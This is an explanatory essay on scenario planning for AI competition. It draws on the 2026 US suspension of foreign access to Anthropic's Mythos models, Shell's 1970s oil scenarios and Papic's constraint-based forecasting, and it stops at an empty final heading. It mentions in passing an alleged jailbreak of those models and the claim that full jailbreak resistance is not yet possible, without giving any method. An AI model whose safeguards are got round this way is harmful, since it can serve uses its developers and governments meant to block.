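# Scenario planning for AI competition: how constraints narrow the futures that states and companies plan for

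## What scenario planning is and why it is applied to AI competition

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions whose outcomes depend on conditions nobody can predict. Planners describe several ways events could go, then ask how well each available choice would work in each one. The method grew out of American military research in the 1950s, and oil companies began using it in the late 1960s. Governments and companies now apply it to competition in artificial intelligence (AI), the rivalry over who builds the most capable systems and who gets to use them.

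In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, the American AI company Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, its most advanced model. The EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Mythos 5, and of its more limited public version Fable 5, by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company complied by switching both models off for every customer. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted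 the restrictions eighteen days later, after a review. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

After that, other governments had to decide how far to rely on American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*), and his government had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. Austria wanted the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, discussed giving a few "trusted partners" access to the best American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’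 access for cutting-edge US AI models*). The EU's most senior digital policy official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to ask for guarantees but did not get any (Reiners, 2026, *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*).

Each of these responses suits a different future. A Canadian-European alternative is worth the money if Washington cuts access again and the partners can build something close to the best models. If access stays open, they will have paid for an expensive duplicate. Hosting Anthropic's servers in Europe helps little if American law still governs who may use the models running on them. Reiners thinks the fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. He says officials reacted in haste to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) with the only legal tool they had, and that a White House bent on coercing allies has less self-destructive ways to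 do it. He may well be right about the motive, but foreign users lost the models anyway, so even a government that accepts his reading has to work out what it would do in a second cut-off.

### Scenario, forecast, plan and constraint

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that planners write to test decisions, not to predict what will happen. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that is specific enough to score later. A plan is a course of action that an organisation commits money and people to. A constraint is a limit on what an actor can do, or on which conditions can be true at the same time. The table gives an example of each, all about whether the British government will have access to the best American models at the end of 2028. The wording and the 25% figure are invented.

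| Form | The question of British access in that form | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 25% chance that on 31 December 2028 US rules will bar the British government from using the most capable American model. | The date arrives and someone checks. Across many forecasts at 25%, about one in four should come true. |
| Scenario | By 2028 one American company is far ahead. After a serious cyberattack, Washington keeps that company's best model for its own agencies and a short list of allies. Britain gets a weaker version six months late, and some of its research firms move to the United States. | Its parts contradict one another, or it gives ministers no decision to test. |
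| Plan | Britain will sign contracts with two suppliers and, by 2028, install enough computing power under its own control to keep essential services running on a model it can download. | The future that arrives makes it useless or ruinously dear. |
| Constraint | Britain cannot replace a withdrawn American model with an equal one of its own within a few months. | The limit turns out to be softer than planners thought. |

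An analysis reported by the University of Oxford supports the constraint in the last row. It found that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of it. Foreign companies, or their governments, could make servers on British soil unusable by restricting access. *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a parliamentary committee also cited the American restrictions as a sign that foreign powers could remove key technologies. A planner who accepts the figures can rule out any scenario in which Britain responds to a sudden cut-off by quickly training a rival to Mythos on its own machines. The forecast in the first row, a 25% chance, does not rule out either outcome.

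A government planning for AI competition needs scenarios as well as forecasts, because the events in question have few precedents and depend on the choices of a few people. Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary federal vetting of advanced models before their release. Anyone who extrapolated from it would have failed to predict the June order, which ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Forecasters can still usefully estimate the probability of such an event, but a government also needs to know what it would do if the event happened, even if it is unlikely.

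### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, an American game theorist, is often credited with inventing scenario planning. In the 1950s, at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, he wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might begin and spread. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, so he had no record to extrapolate from. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) recounts how a similar practice arose in France at about the same time, in the work of Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. The Americans came to attach probabilities to their outcomes, while the French were more interested in which future ought to happen.

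The oil company Royal Dutch Shell turned to scenarios because it was disappointed with forecasting. In 1965 it introduced a computer system, the Unified Planning Machinery, to project its cash flow six years ahead. The system got a lot wrong even within those six years, and many of the company's commitments ran longer. Executives shut it down in the early 1970s. Also in 1965, Shell had assigned Ted Newland, a company veteran in London, to think about the future. His group, which the French planner Pierre Wack later joined, completed its first formal round of scenarios in November 1971. Newland and Wack, who made their reputation with the oil crisis of 1973, knew both older schools but followed neither. They required above all that a scenario be plausible, and they did not assign probabilities or recommend a particular future.

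Wilkinson and Kupers cite an estimate from a US government report in the early 2000s that 85% of the scenario studies surveyed had copied or adapted Shell's process. They also cite a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 65% of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011. These figures show that the method is popular, but not that it works well. Wilkinson is a former Shell scenario planner and Kupers a former Shell executive, though they report that Shell nearly closed its scenario planning operation at least three times.

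Governments set up their own foresight units. Singapore opened a scenario planning office under its prime minister in 1995. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, first developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023. Its newer edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, has five, with titles ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Britain has since given similar work to an economic research body. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*, the institute is to connect possible paths of AI development to economy-wide outcomes and make sure that policy conclusions hold despite the remaining uncertainty.

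### The usual steps

Most practitioners follow roughly the same sequence of steps. Suppose a health ministry in a country that buys its AI from abroad must choose the AI system its hospitals will use until 2031.

The ministry begins with that decision and that date because the exercise would otherwise have no limits, since almost anything might matter to "the future of AI". Ged Davis, who led Shell's scenario team from 1999 to 2003, held that every successful scenario starts from the dilemmas of the people it is for. Planners learn about those dilemmas by asking the people who face them. Joseph Jaworski, one of Davis's predecessors, spent six months interviewing more than 100 Shell executives for three or four hours each.

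The planners next list the driving forces, which are developments outside the ministry's control that would change how its choice turns out: the speed of AI progress, the price of the best models, American export policy, privacy law, and the number of elderly patients. They then separate what is fixed from what is uncertain. The number of people over 75 in 2031 is nearly settled, because all of them are alive today and death rates change slowly. American export policy is uncertain, as events in June 2026 showed.

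The planners build a few scenarios from the open questions. Each is a story that gives a cause for every development and includes enough numbers to expose contradictions. Planners choose how many to write on practical grounds. Shell's team began with six or seven. By the mid-1970s it commonly wrote three, but found that managers treated the middle one as a best guess, which defeated the purpose of writing several. From 1989 it usually wrote two.

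The ministry can now test its options against each scenario. A contract with an American company gives hospitals the best tool if access stays open, but leaves them with nothing if it is cut off. A model that the ministry downloads and runs on its own servers keeps working through a cut-off, though doctors may have to use weaker software for years. Paying for both costs more in every scenario. The ministry can see from the scenarios what it would be accepting with each option, but to choose, it still has to judge how bad a week without the system would be and, at least roughly, how likely.

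The last step is to name the events that would show which scenario is unfolding, and to watch for them. For the ministry, these would include a signed "trusted partners" agreement or a second American directive. It helps to decide how to respond to such events beforehand, when there is no time pressure.

### Who competes, and over what

The United States and China lead in AI. One measure of their lead is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% and China 15% of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

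Private companies build these models, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Segal treats them as powers in their own right, partly because of the money behind them. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, whereas the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The companies also understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them. But their power is limited, as Anthropic showed when it obeyed the June order within hours despite disagreeing with it.

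Several Chinese companies compete by publishing open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are the best-known families. Reiners judges them comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. They also appeal to users because no foreign government can switch off a copy that sits on the user's own machines. A weaker developer can narrow the gap with the leaders by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

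Chip makers supply all of them. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their circuits. Huawei is China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Because so few firms can do this work, governments try to steer AI through export controls, which are laws that restrict the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners. The US government had used them to restrict China's chip supply for years before it applied them to Anthropic's models.

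The middle powers are countries with some technological or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. Segal includes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea; Britain and Canada also belong in the group. Many hope to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, or to gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it. Segal doubts that they can catch up if AI development continues to require enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital. Winter-Levy (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every technological future. The two positions are compatible, since a country can control a chokepoint without building a frontier model.

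How much this competition matters depends on how AI develops. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field. Models have so far improved at predictable rates as their size, data and compute grew, a pattern described by scaling laws. Many leaders of the frontier companies expect these laws to continue to hold. On that view, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. A government that expects superintelligence soon may accept almost any terms for a place in the American supply chain, while a more sceptical one can wait for cheaper models.

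### Too many futures

Someone planning for AI competition might ask eight yes-or-no questions: whether (1) AI will keep improving at its recent pace, (2) the best models will stay well ahead of the cheap ones, (3) American companies can stop rivals from distilling their models, (4) Chinese companies will keep giving their weights away, (5) China will make enough advanced chips of its own, (6) Washington will cut off its allies again, (7) the middle powers will build anything together, and (8) electricity supply will keep up with new data centres. These questions allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of answers. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the count, so ten give 1,024. With three possible answers each, eight questions give 3⁸ = 6,561.

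A set of 256 scenarios is too long for any cabinet to read. Winter-Levy reduces it to four by keeping only two questions, how fast AI progresses and how far the best systems are ahead of the cheap ones. He concedes that the two are not fully independent, because heavy spending on compute may produce both fast progress and a lasting lead. An analyst who kept a different pair of questions would get four different scenarios, so the choice of questions needs a defence.

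Wack had the same problem at Shell. At first he let his team consider any scenario that nobody could show to be implausible by logical reasoning, but he later dropped the rule because it let through too many. For example, it is logically possible for Britain to train the world's best model next spring, but Britain controls too few chips to do it. Planners have to do most of the narrowing with facts like this about what states and companies are able to do, and they have to check whether each fact will still hold at the date they have chosen.

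## Predetermined elements: how Shell narrowed its futures before the 1973 oil crisis

Wack found many of the facts he needed in what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) illustrated the idea with the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper part of the river's basin, a flood will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days. It will reach Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. People in Benares can get about a week's warning just from knowing that the rain has fallen and how fast the river flows.

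The release of an open-weight AI model is a similar event. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back. Any scenario for later years must therefore include people who can run the model, although what they will do with it remains open. Wack thought there were seldom enough predetermined elements to justify a single forecast, and that planners went wrong more often by observing badly than by reasoning badly.

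### The first scenarios

Wack began to look for predetermined elements after finding that the scenarios he had written without them were of little use. In 1970, when he worked for Shell's French company, he wrote four scenarios by combining the possible answers to two questions. One was whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil in France, would be plentiful or scarce. The other was whether France would keep or liberalise the rules that favoured its national oil companies. The scenarios pointed to simple, conflicting strategies and did not help managers choose between them.

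Shell's planners in London wrote another four scenarios in 1971. The first continued existing trends and came almost entirely from the Unified Planning Machinery, the company's computer system. In the second, oil-producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, when the Tehran Agreement that set those taxes came up for renegotiation. In the third, economic growth was half the rate in the first, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers did not know what to do with them.

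These managers were used to uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling without knowing what was in the ground, but they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways to spread the risk. They learned from the scenarios that growth might be high or low, which they already knew. The scenarios included no theory of what would make growth high or low, so the managers could not use their judgement.

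Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, remembers the early work as having more effect than Wack admits. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, writes that the planners' early expectations for nuclear power led Shell in 1973 to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a high-temperature reactor. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, also credited Newland and his colleagues with Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the share in 1981. If Jefferson is right, the early scenarios led Shell to make at least one large, poor decision.

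### Who could pump more oil, and who wanted to

In 1972 the planners looked more closely at where the world's extra oil would come from, starting with demand. For many years the industrial countries' oil imports had risen by about one million barrels a day each year, and then by about two million. The planners expected much larger increases from the mid-1970s. American oil production had peaked, and American gas production levelled off in 1972. The United States had too few nuclear plants to fill the gap, yet forecasts of nuclear power had discouraged companies from developing coal. Even 3% or 4% growth in American energy demand would require a great deal of imported oil. Japan's demand for oil was growing by some 20% a year. Much of this was predetermined, like the flooding that follows heavy rain on the upper Ganges, because a power station not yet under construction in 1972 would not replace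 much oil by 1975.

Most of the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East. The planners asked how much oil each exporting country had and how much revenue its government could usefully spend, which Wack called its absorptive capacity. A government that already has more money than it can usefully spend has little reason to pump faster, because inflation reduces the value of its savings and oil left in the ground may become more valuable.

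Saudi Arabia had the clearest reason to produce less oil than the oil companies planned for. Their plans implied that it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn its government far more than it could usefully spend. The Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, said that leaving crude in the ground was far more profitable than banking the proceeds. Iran had plenty to spend money on, but the planners expected its reserves to start shrinking after about five years and thought it would then prefer higher prices to higher production. Wack wrote that they would do the same in Iran's position.

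Wack sorted the main exporters into four groups:

| | Limited reserves | Ample reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity to spend revenue | Libya, Qatar | Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi, Kuwait |
| Ample capacity to spend revenue | Algeria, Venezuela, Indonesia | Nigeria, Iraq, Iran |

He concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend, yet he had put Nigeria, Iraq and Iran in the group that had both. He had some defence for Iran, whose reserves would soon start to shrink, and for Nigeria, whose desire to produce, he noted, would change if exploration there went badly, but he gave no such reason for Iraq.

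Wack could have made his case with the weaker claim that the countries with the most oil to spare had the least need to sell it. By his figures, meeting the expected demand in 1985 would take 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia alone. If the Saudis stopped at half of that, other countries would have to produce another 12 million. Wack expected most producers to reach their technical limit by 1976, so Nigeria, Iraq and Iran could hardly have filled such a gap even if all three had wanted to.

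Shell's planners also looked for ways to divide the members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on Wack's papers. They saw an opportunity in the different interests of members that needed money quickly and those that did not. They concluded that Africa, and the Niger Delta in particular, was a more promising place to explore than the Middle East.

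### The three miracles

In September 1972 Wack's team presented Shell's top managers with six scenarios in two families. In the three A scenarios, oil ran short around 1975. Private companies dealt with the shortage in one, governments intervened in another, and nobody solved it in the third. In the B family there was somehow enough oil.

The planners did not believe the B scenarios. They wrote them to show managers who were still ordering tankers and building refineries what would have to be true for those plans to work. One B scenario required ten years of low growth, although a boom was already starting and governments would not accept rising unemployment. Another required producers and consumers to cooperate with great foresight, and Wack admitted he could not justify it rationally. He called the third the "three-miracles" scenario.

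The first miracle was finding and producing the oil. Besides the 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, the scenario required 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada, or 43 million in all. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in each oil province taken singly. They saw only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces at once. Wack did not put a figure on that chance or say how many provinces there were, but it is easy to calculate for a given number if the results are independent, meaning that success in one province does not change the odds in another:

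- With three provinces, the chance is 0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%.
- With five, it is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24%.

The results were probably not independent. A better method of surveying rock, or a price rise that paid for more drilling, would help in every province. If each success raised the chance in the next province from 30% to 60%, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 10.8%, four times as high as if the results were independent. For five provinces it would be 3.9%, sixteen times as high. If the provinces always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 30% however many there were. Success in one province could also make success elsewhere less likely, for example if a company sent drilling rigs to Alaska and had fewer left for Africa. The chance for three provinces would then fall below 2.7%.

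Wack called the required production "clearly an impossibility", but a 30% chance in each province does not establish that. If the provinces' outcomes were moderately dependent on each other, the overall chance would be one in ten, which is high enough for a company to take seriously. His case against the scenario therefore rested heavily on the other two miracles. The second was political, because every major producer would have to run down its reserves to suit its customers, including governments that could only put the money in the bank. The third was a matter of luck, because producers would have no spare capacity to cope with a natural disaster, an unusually high peak in demand or a war in the Middle East, where one broke out thirteen months after the presentation.

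A government that hopes to build its own frontier AI model can use the same method. It can list the chips, electricity, staff and money it would need, then estimate how likely it is to get all of them by its target date. It should not simply multiply the separate chances, because a government with enough money can overcome several shortages at once.

### A crisis two years early

In 1973, according to Wack, the planners began to treat a rapid rise in oil prices and limits on production as predetermined, rather than as one possibility among several. They did not know when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise or how governments would react. They dropped the B scenarios and wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years later, so that managers could see what it would cost to prepare too early.

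The disruption came sooner than Shell's 1972 scenarios had projected. They had placed it in 1975, when the Tehran Agreement was due for renegotiation. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies because of American and British support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and oil prices roughly quadrupled. Shell's leaders had earlier expected a crisis even later than 1975. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, a history that draws on British government archives, reports that the Shell chairman David Barran met Prime Minister Edward Heath in October 1971 and warned him of a major energy crisis in ten to twenty-five years.

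The planners also underestimated the price. According to Jefferson, a Shell paper of January 1971 put the maximum oil price for 1975 at $2.75 a barrel. The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was still only $6.15. Jefferson says that he had told Barran to expect $10 to $12, and that he was proved right.

Wack called both the growth in oil demand and the producers' response predetermined. The growth in demand was close to that, but the forecast of the producers' response rested on a judgement about what governments would want. Shell's planners could work out from a country's reserves and budget that it would probably want to limit production. People on the Ganges can predict when a flood will arrive because they know roughly how fast water moves downstream, but the planners had no similar way to predict when a government would act, and a war might change its plans overnight.

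The planners were right that producers would restrict supply, but they may have been partly wrong about why. Jefferson recalls that many people in Shell, including his colleagues on the scenario team, expected countries with large oil surpluses to have trouble recycling the money, but that the countries had no serious problems. If they could easily invest the surplus money, their limited ability to spend it at home was a weaker reason to leave oil in the ground than Wack supposed.

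Wack may also have remembered his team as more certain than it was. In 1985 he wrote of the disruption, "we knew it would happen". According to Jefferson, Shell's report of May 1973 called its crisis scenario "an extreme assumption", though it urged governments to pay attention. Wack labelled the 1973 scenarios "the Rapids", but Jefferson traces the label to October 1974, a year after the embargo began. Wilkinson and Kupers date two scenarios about a likely energy shortage to nine months after January 1973, about when the embargo began. There is better evidence that the planners foresaw the general direction of events, since all three A scenarios in their January 1973 scenario book included sudden changes in the price and availability of oil before 1980.

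Few managers changed their plans before the crisis. The 1972 presentations went well, and Wack's team thought it had won over many of its listeners. But in the following months it found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack had good reason to report a higher figure, so the true share was probably no larger. He adds that the embargo convinced any remaining doubters, but by then the crisis had already begun.

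### How much the scenarios helped Shell

Shell (2013) says that the 1973 scenarios helped it gain billions of dollars by selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. "The Man Who Saw the Future", an article in the business magazine strategy+business, credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors to the crisis in advance. Showing that the scenarios led to these gains would require comparing Shell with oil companies that did not use scenarios, because any company might have stopped building refineries once the price of oil had quadrupled.

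Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traced how the success story spread. Art Kleiner, the journalist who wrote the magazine article, had first written about Wack in 1989, after Napier Collyns, one of Wack's former colleagues, suggested the subject to Kleiner's editor. Kleiner then ghostwrote books praising Shell's scenarios for two other Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. Collyns and Schwartz also helped found Global Business Network, a consultancy that sold scenario planning to other companies. Two earlier articles by Shell staff and executives, from 1979 and 1980, had described scenarios as an ordinary business tool without mentioning Wack. Fosbrook considers the link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable.

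Historians checking this story depend partly on papers collected by people who told it. According to the Oxford Futures Library's *Pierre Wack Memorial Library* page, Collyns founded the main collection of Wack's papers and gave it to an Oxford college in 2005. Andersson, who used the collection, writes of the "mythologization" of Shell's scenarios. She thinks Shell used them largely to influence how managers, governments and the public saw the future of oil, at a time when OPEC and environmentalists were both arguing that oil was a limited resource. A planner with that purpose has a reason to choose futures that suit the company, even if others would be more useful for testing its decisions.

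Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell employees, interviewed almost every surviving member of the company's scenario teams and found no solid example of Shell anticipating events, including the crises of the 1970s, better than other companies. They do cite the historian Keetie Sluyterman's milder judgement that Shell was perhaps quicker than others to notice changes in markets and culture. Turnbull confirms that other oil companies, including BP, also warned governments of a coming shortage before 1973.

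Turnbull nevertheless thinks Fosbrook goes too far in doubting that the scenarios affected what Shell did. After Newland warned in 1967 of a coming crisis, the company began to invest in uranium enrichment, South African coal and the mining group Billiton. It also paid for geophysical research that helped it and Esso discover the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. Looking ahead did influence these decisions, but through work that Newland had begun years before Wack's team sorted the producers into four groups.

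The 1972 analysis had a clearer influence on the British government. In May 1973, Heath's policy unit, which employed several people from Shell, finished an energy report with three scenarios of its own. In the worst, oil reached $9 a barrel, which was closer to the eventual price than anything in Shell's January scenarios. But the Department of Trade and Industry still expected prices to fall, and Heath had to call a private meeting to discuss why his advisers disagreed. When the embargo began, the unit was still drafting a study of how Britain could save energy.

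## Constraints and preferences: what governments and companies want and what they can do

Shell's planners used oil-producing countries' reserves and budgets to work out what those countries would probably do. Marko Papic's *Geopolitical Alpha* (2021) turned this kind of reasoning into a general rule that political forecasters should study the limits on a leader and pay much less attention to what the leader wants.

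Papic, now an investment strategist, relied on an early version of the rule in May 2010, when he was the Europe analyst at Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm in Texas. Germany's president had just resigned during the euro crisis, and a hedge fund told Papic it was selling everything. Papic did not know who the president was, but he answered that the resignation was irrelevant because the office is ceremonial. He also had a view of what the crisis would force German politicians and voters to accept, and one resignation was unlikely to change it.

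### The argument and the ranking

Papic's case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A leader's preferences are optional. Leaders can give them up, and can act on them only as far as constraints allow.
2. Material constraints are not optional, and a leader cannot wish them away.
3. Constraints are easier to observe than preferences. Anyone can look up a budget deficit, but few people can find out what a president really wants.
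4. A forecaster with limited time should therefore rely on constraints.

In the CFA Institute interview *Marko Papic* (2020), Papic gave the Greek debt crisis of 2015 as an example. The Greek government was threatening a showdown with Europe and may even have wanted to leave the euro. But the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion whose support a majority normally needs, wanted to stay. Papic says this made the outcome clear. He still thinks preferences matter, and would study them too if he had unlimited time. He calls his approach a framework because it is looser than a theory, and says it does not always work.

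Papic ranks political constraints first, according to Blasco's (2021) review of the book. These include the government's majority, its popularity and the opinion of the median voter. Economic and financial constraints, such as debt, inflation and the value of the currency, come second. Geopolitical constraints, which come from a country's location, are third. Blasco suspects that Papic was settling a score with Stratfor's founder, George Friedman, who bases much of his forecasting on geography.

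Papic considers legal limits only when nothing else constrains a leader, because politicians are good at getting around the law. He calls these limits "hybrids" of constraint and preference. Yet his first example depended on law, since the German president was irrelevant only because the constitution gave him so little power.

In a chapter on time, subtitled "When Preferences Run Down the Clock", Papic accepts that an irrational leader may defy constraints for a while, but expects them to prevail eventually. He makes an exception for a "hysterical society", in which the voters themselves ignore reality, and admits that nobody can forecast how long such a society would take to recover.

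Papic also applied the framework to China, arguing that Beijing is more constrained than American officials think because it must keep its middle class content and international turmoil would endanger growth. But he added that Beijing would respond with aggression if the United States pushed so hard on trade that China might never become a rich country. The need for growth can explain either caution or aggression, so an analyst has to know how China's leaders think they can best protect growth.

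### Objections to the premises

In *How to Forecast Policy Decisions*, Carlo Gallo objects that nobody can identify a constraint without knowing the goal. A busy road constrains someone who must cross it to reach the grocer, but not someone going to a chemist on the near side. Gallo thinks that nearly all leaders want above all to gain and keep power. In a democracy this usually means serving a majority, so an analyst who assumes that the leader cares most about national prosperity will often make the right forecast for the wrong reason. That assumption is more dangerous with an autocrat, who can damage the economy and stay in office.

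The Greek example has a related weakness. Voters' wish to keep the euro constrained the Greek government, so Papic's highest-ranked constraint consists of other people's preferences. Pollsters can measure voters' preferences more easily than a diplomat can find out what a prime minister wants, which is a good reason to begin with voters' preferences. But voters can change their minds, and governments can try to persuade them.

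The second premise, that constraints are not optional, is too strong for much of what Papic counts as a constraint. A leader may decide to go ahead with a policy despite debt or sanctions. A leader may also be able to remove a constraint, for example by building power stations to end an electricity shortage.

As for the third premise, Gallo points out that leaders act on constraints as they perceive them. Their ideology affects what they perceive, and so do subordinates reluctant to deliver bad news. An analyst who correctly assesses a country's army may still forecast wrongly if its president misjudges the army's strength.

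### The test of Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed prominent expert forecasts from the preceding months, mostly in English. The great majority had considered an invasion improbable, as had Driedger and Polianskii themselves. Many of the forecasters reasoned that it would bring Russia casualties and sanctions and weaken support for the regime. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, for example, surveyed the risks and drawbacks for Putin and forecast that he was very unlikely to invade.

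Friedman, who had by then founded another forecasting company, Geopolitical Futures, told The John Batchelor Show on 13 December 2021 that Putin did not intend to attack. He later conceded the error in *My Mistake on Ukraine*. He had believed that Russia needed to recover Ukraine in some way, as a buffer against its enemies, but could do so without a full-scale invasion. In *Forecasting Russia*, he now describes forecasting as understanding first what a country must have and then what constrains it, so a forecast made this way cannot start from constraints alone.

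Papic told the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots in September 2022 that he had put the probability of a war at 50%. His interviewer remembered a relatively low figure. Even if Papic is right, someone who knew nothing about Russia could have chosen 50%. Papic said he "got the decision wrong", but he defended the framework, saying it had shown how an invasion would go. He had thought that Russia's army could not carry out such an operation, and in northern Ukraine it failed. He argued that an investor who misjudged Putin's decision could still profit from understanding its consequences.

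The defence is partly convincing. Ivan Timofeev, who directs a Russian foreign policy institute and had himself thought war unlikely, similarly wrote three weeks after the invasion that the experts had been wrong about the decision but right about its consequences (Timofeev 2022). But Papic did not get all the consequences right. In March 2022 he told the podcast What Goes Up, in *Markets in Wartime*, "I give Putin 12 months, and I’m taking the under", meaning he expected Putin to fall within a year. He reasoned that Russia had often suffered political upheaval after losing wars it had started, but Putin was still president twelve months later.

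The forecasters correctly judged some of the harm the war would do to Russia but still failed to predict its decision. Driedger and Polianskii attribute this partly to the Russian regime's willingness to take risks in its military operations, which had grown steadily since the mid-2000s. The regime was also wrongly certain that the war would be easier and the Western response weaker than the available information suggested. It had not even moved its financial reserves out of Western institutions, which promptly froze them.

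Misplaced certainty can reverse a decision even when no material constraint changes. In a hypothetical example, a ruler values victory at 100, a failed invasion at −60, and doing nothing at 0.

- An analyst who gives the invasion a 20% chance of success calculates its expected value as 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, and forecasts peace.
- A ruler who believes the chance is 70% calculates 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = +52, and attacks.

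The ruler would attack if he thought his chance of success was above 37.5%, or somewhat lower if he liked taking risks. Even if the analyst had counted every tank correctly, he also needed to know what the ruler believed about his chances.

The constraints were hard to observe. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American research institute CSIS, describes how leading experts badly misjudged Russian and Ukrainian military strength with great confidence. Papic seems to have judged Russia's army better than many specialists who had the same facts. American officials confidently predicted the attack from their own intelligence. According to The Moscow Times' *The World Missed the Warning of 2014 Ukraine Invasion* (2026), senior Kremlin officials looked surprised only three days before it. Secret information about Putin's intentions was more useful for predicting whether he would attack than public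 information about his constraints.

A constraint can also push a leader into action. Geoffrey Roberts (2022), in *Now or never*, interprets Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a preventive war that Putin began because he feared Ukraine would become a greater threat. If Roberts is right, time pressure made war more likely, and analysts who listed only the reasons for waiting would have missed that pressure.

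Driedger and Polianskii do not reject reasoning from costs and benefits, which the better forecasters also used. Those forecasters also considered several causes and questioned their own assumptions. The economist Sergei Guriev, for instance, expected no invasion but warned that Putin might see benefits unknown to outsiders. The lesson for scenario planners is to keep a future in the set even if it would be very damaging to the leader who brings it about.

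### How firm a limit is

Planners can avoid the forecasters' mistake by asking who could change a limit, and how soon.

A *fixed limit* is one that no actor can change within the period of the plan. For example, no one can recall a model's weights once they are published. Vulnerability to jailbreaks may also be a fixed limit in the short term. In June 2026 Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to them, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that complete resistance is impossible for now. A plan for the next year can treat this vulnerability as fixed, but a plan for 2035 should not.

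A *costly limit* is one that an actor can remove by spending enough money, time or political support. Most limits on chips, electricity and capital are costly limits over several years. The sanctions and casualties that Russia faced in 2022 were also costly limits, but the analysts who ruled out an invasion treated them as fixed.

A *policy limit* is a constraint created by another actor's decision. A British hospital could do nothing about the American order that cut off Fable 5, but the Commerce Department could reverse it within hours.

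Planners can rule out a future only when a fixed limit prevents it. For a costly limit, they need to estimate how much it would cost to remove, how soon someone could remove it, and whether anyone might do so. For a policy limit, they need at least one scenario in which the policy changes. The classification depends on the actor as well as the date, since the June order was a limit for the hospital but a choice for Washington.

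### Two models withdrawn for nineteen days

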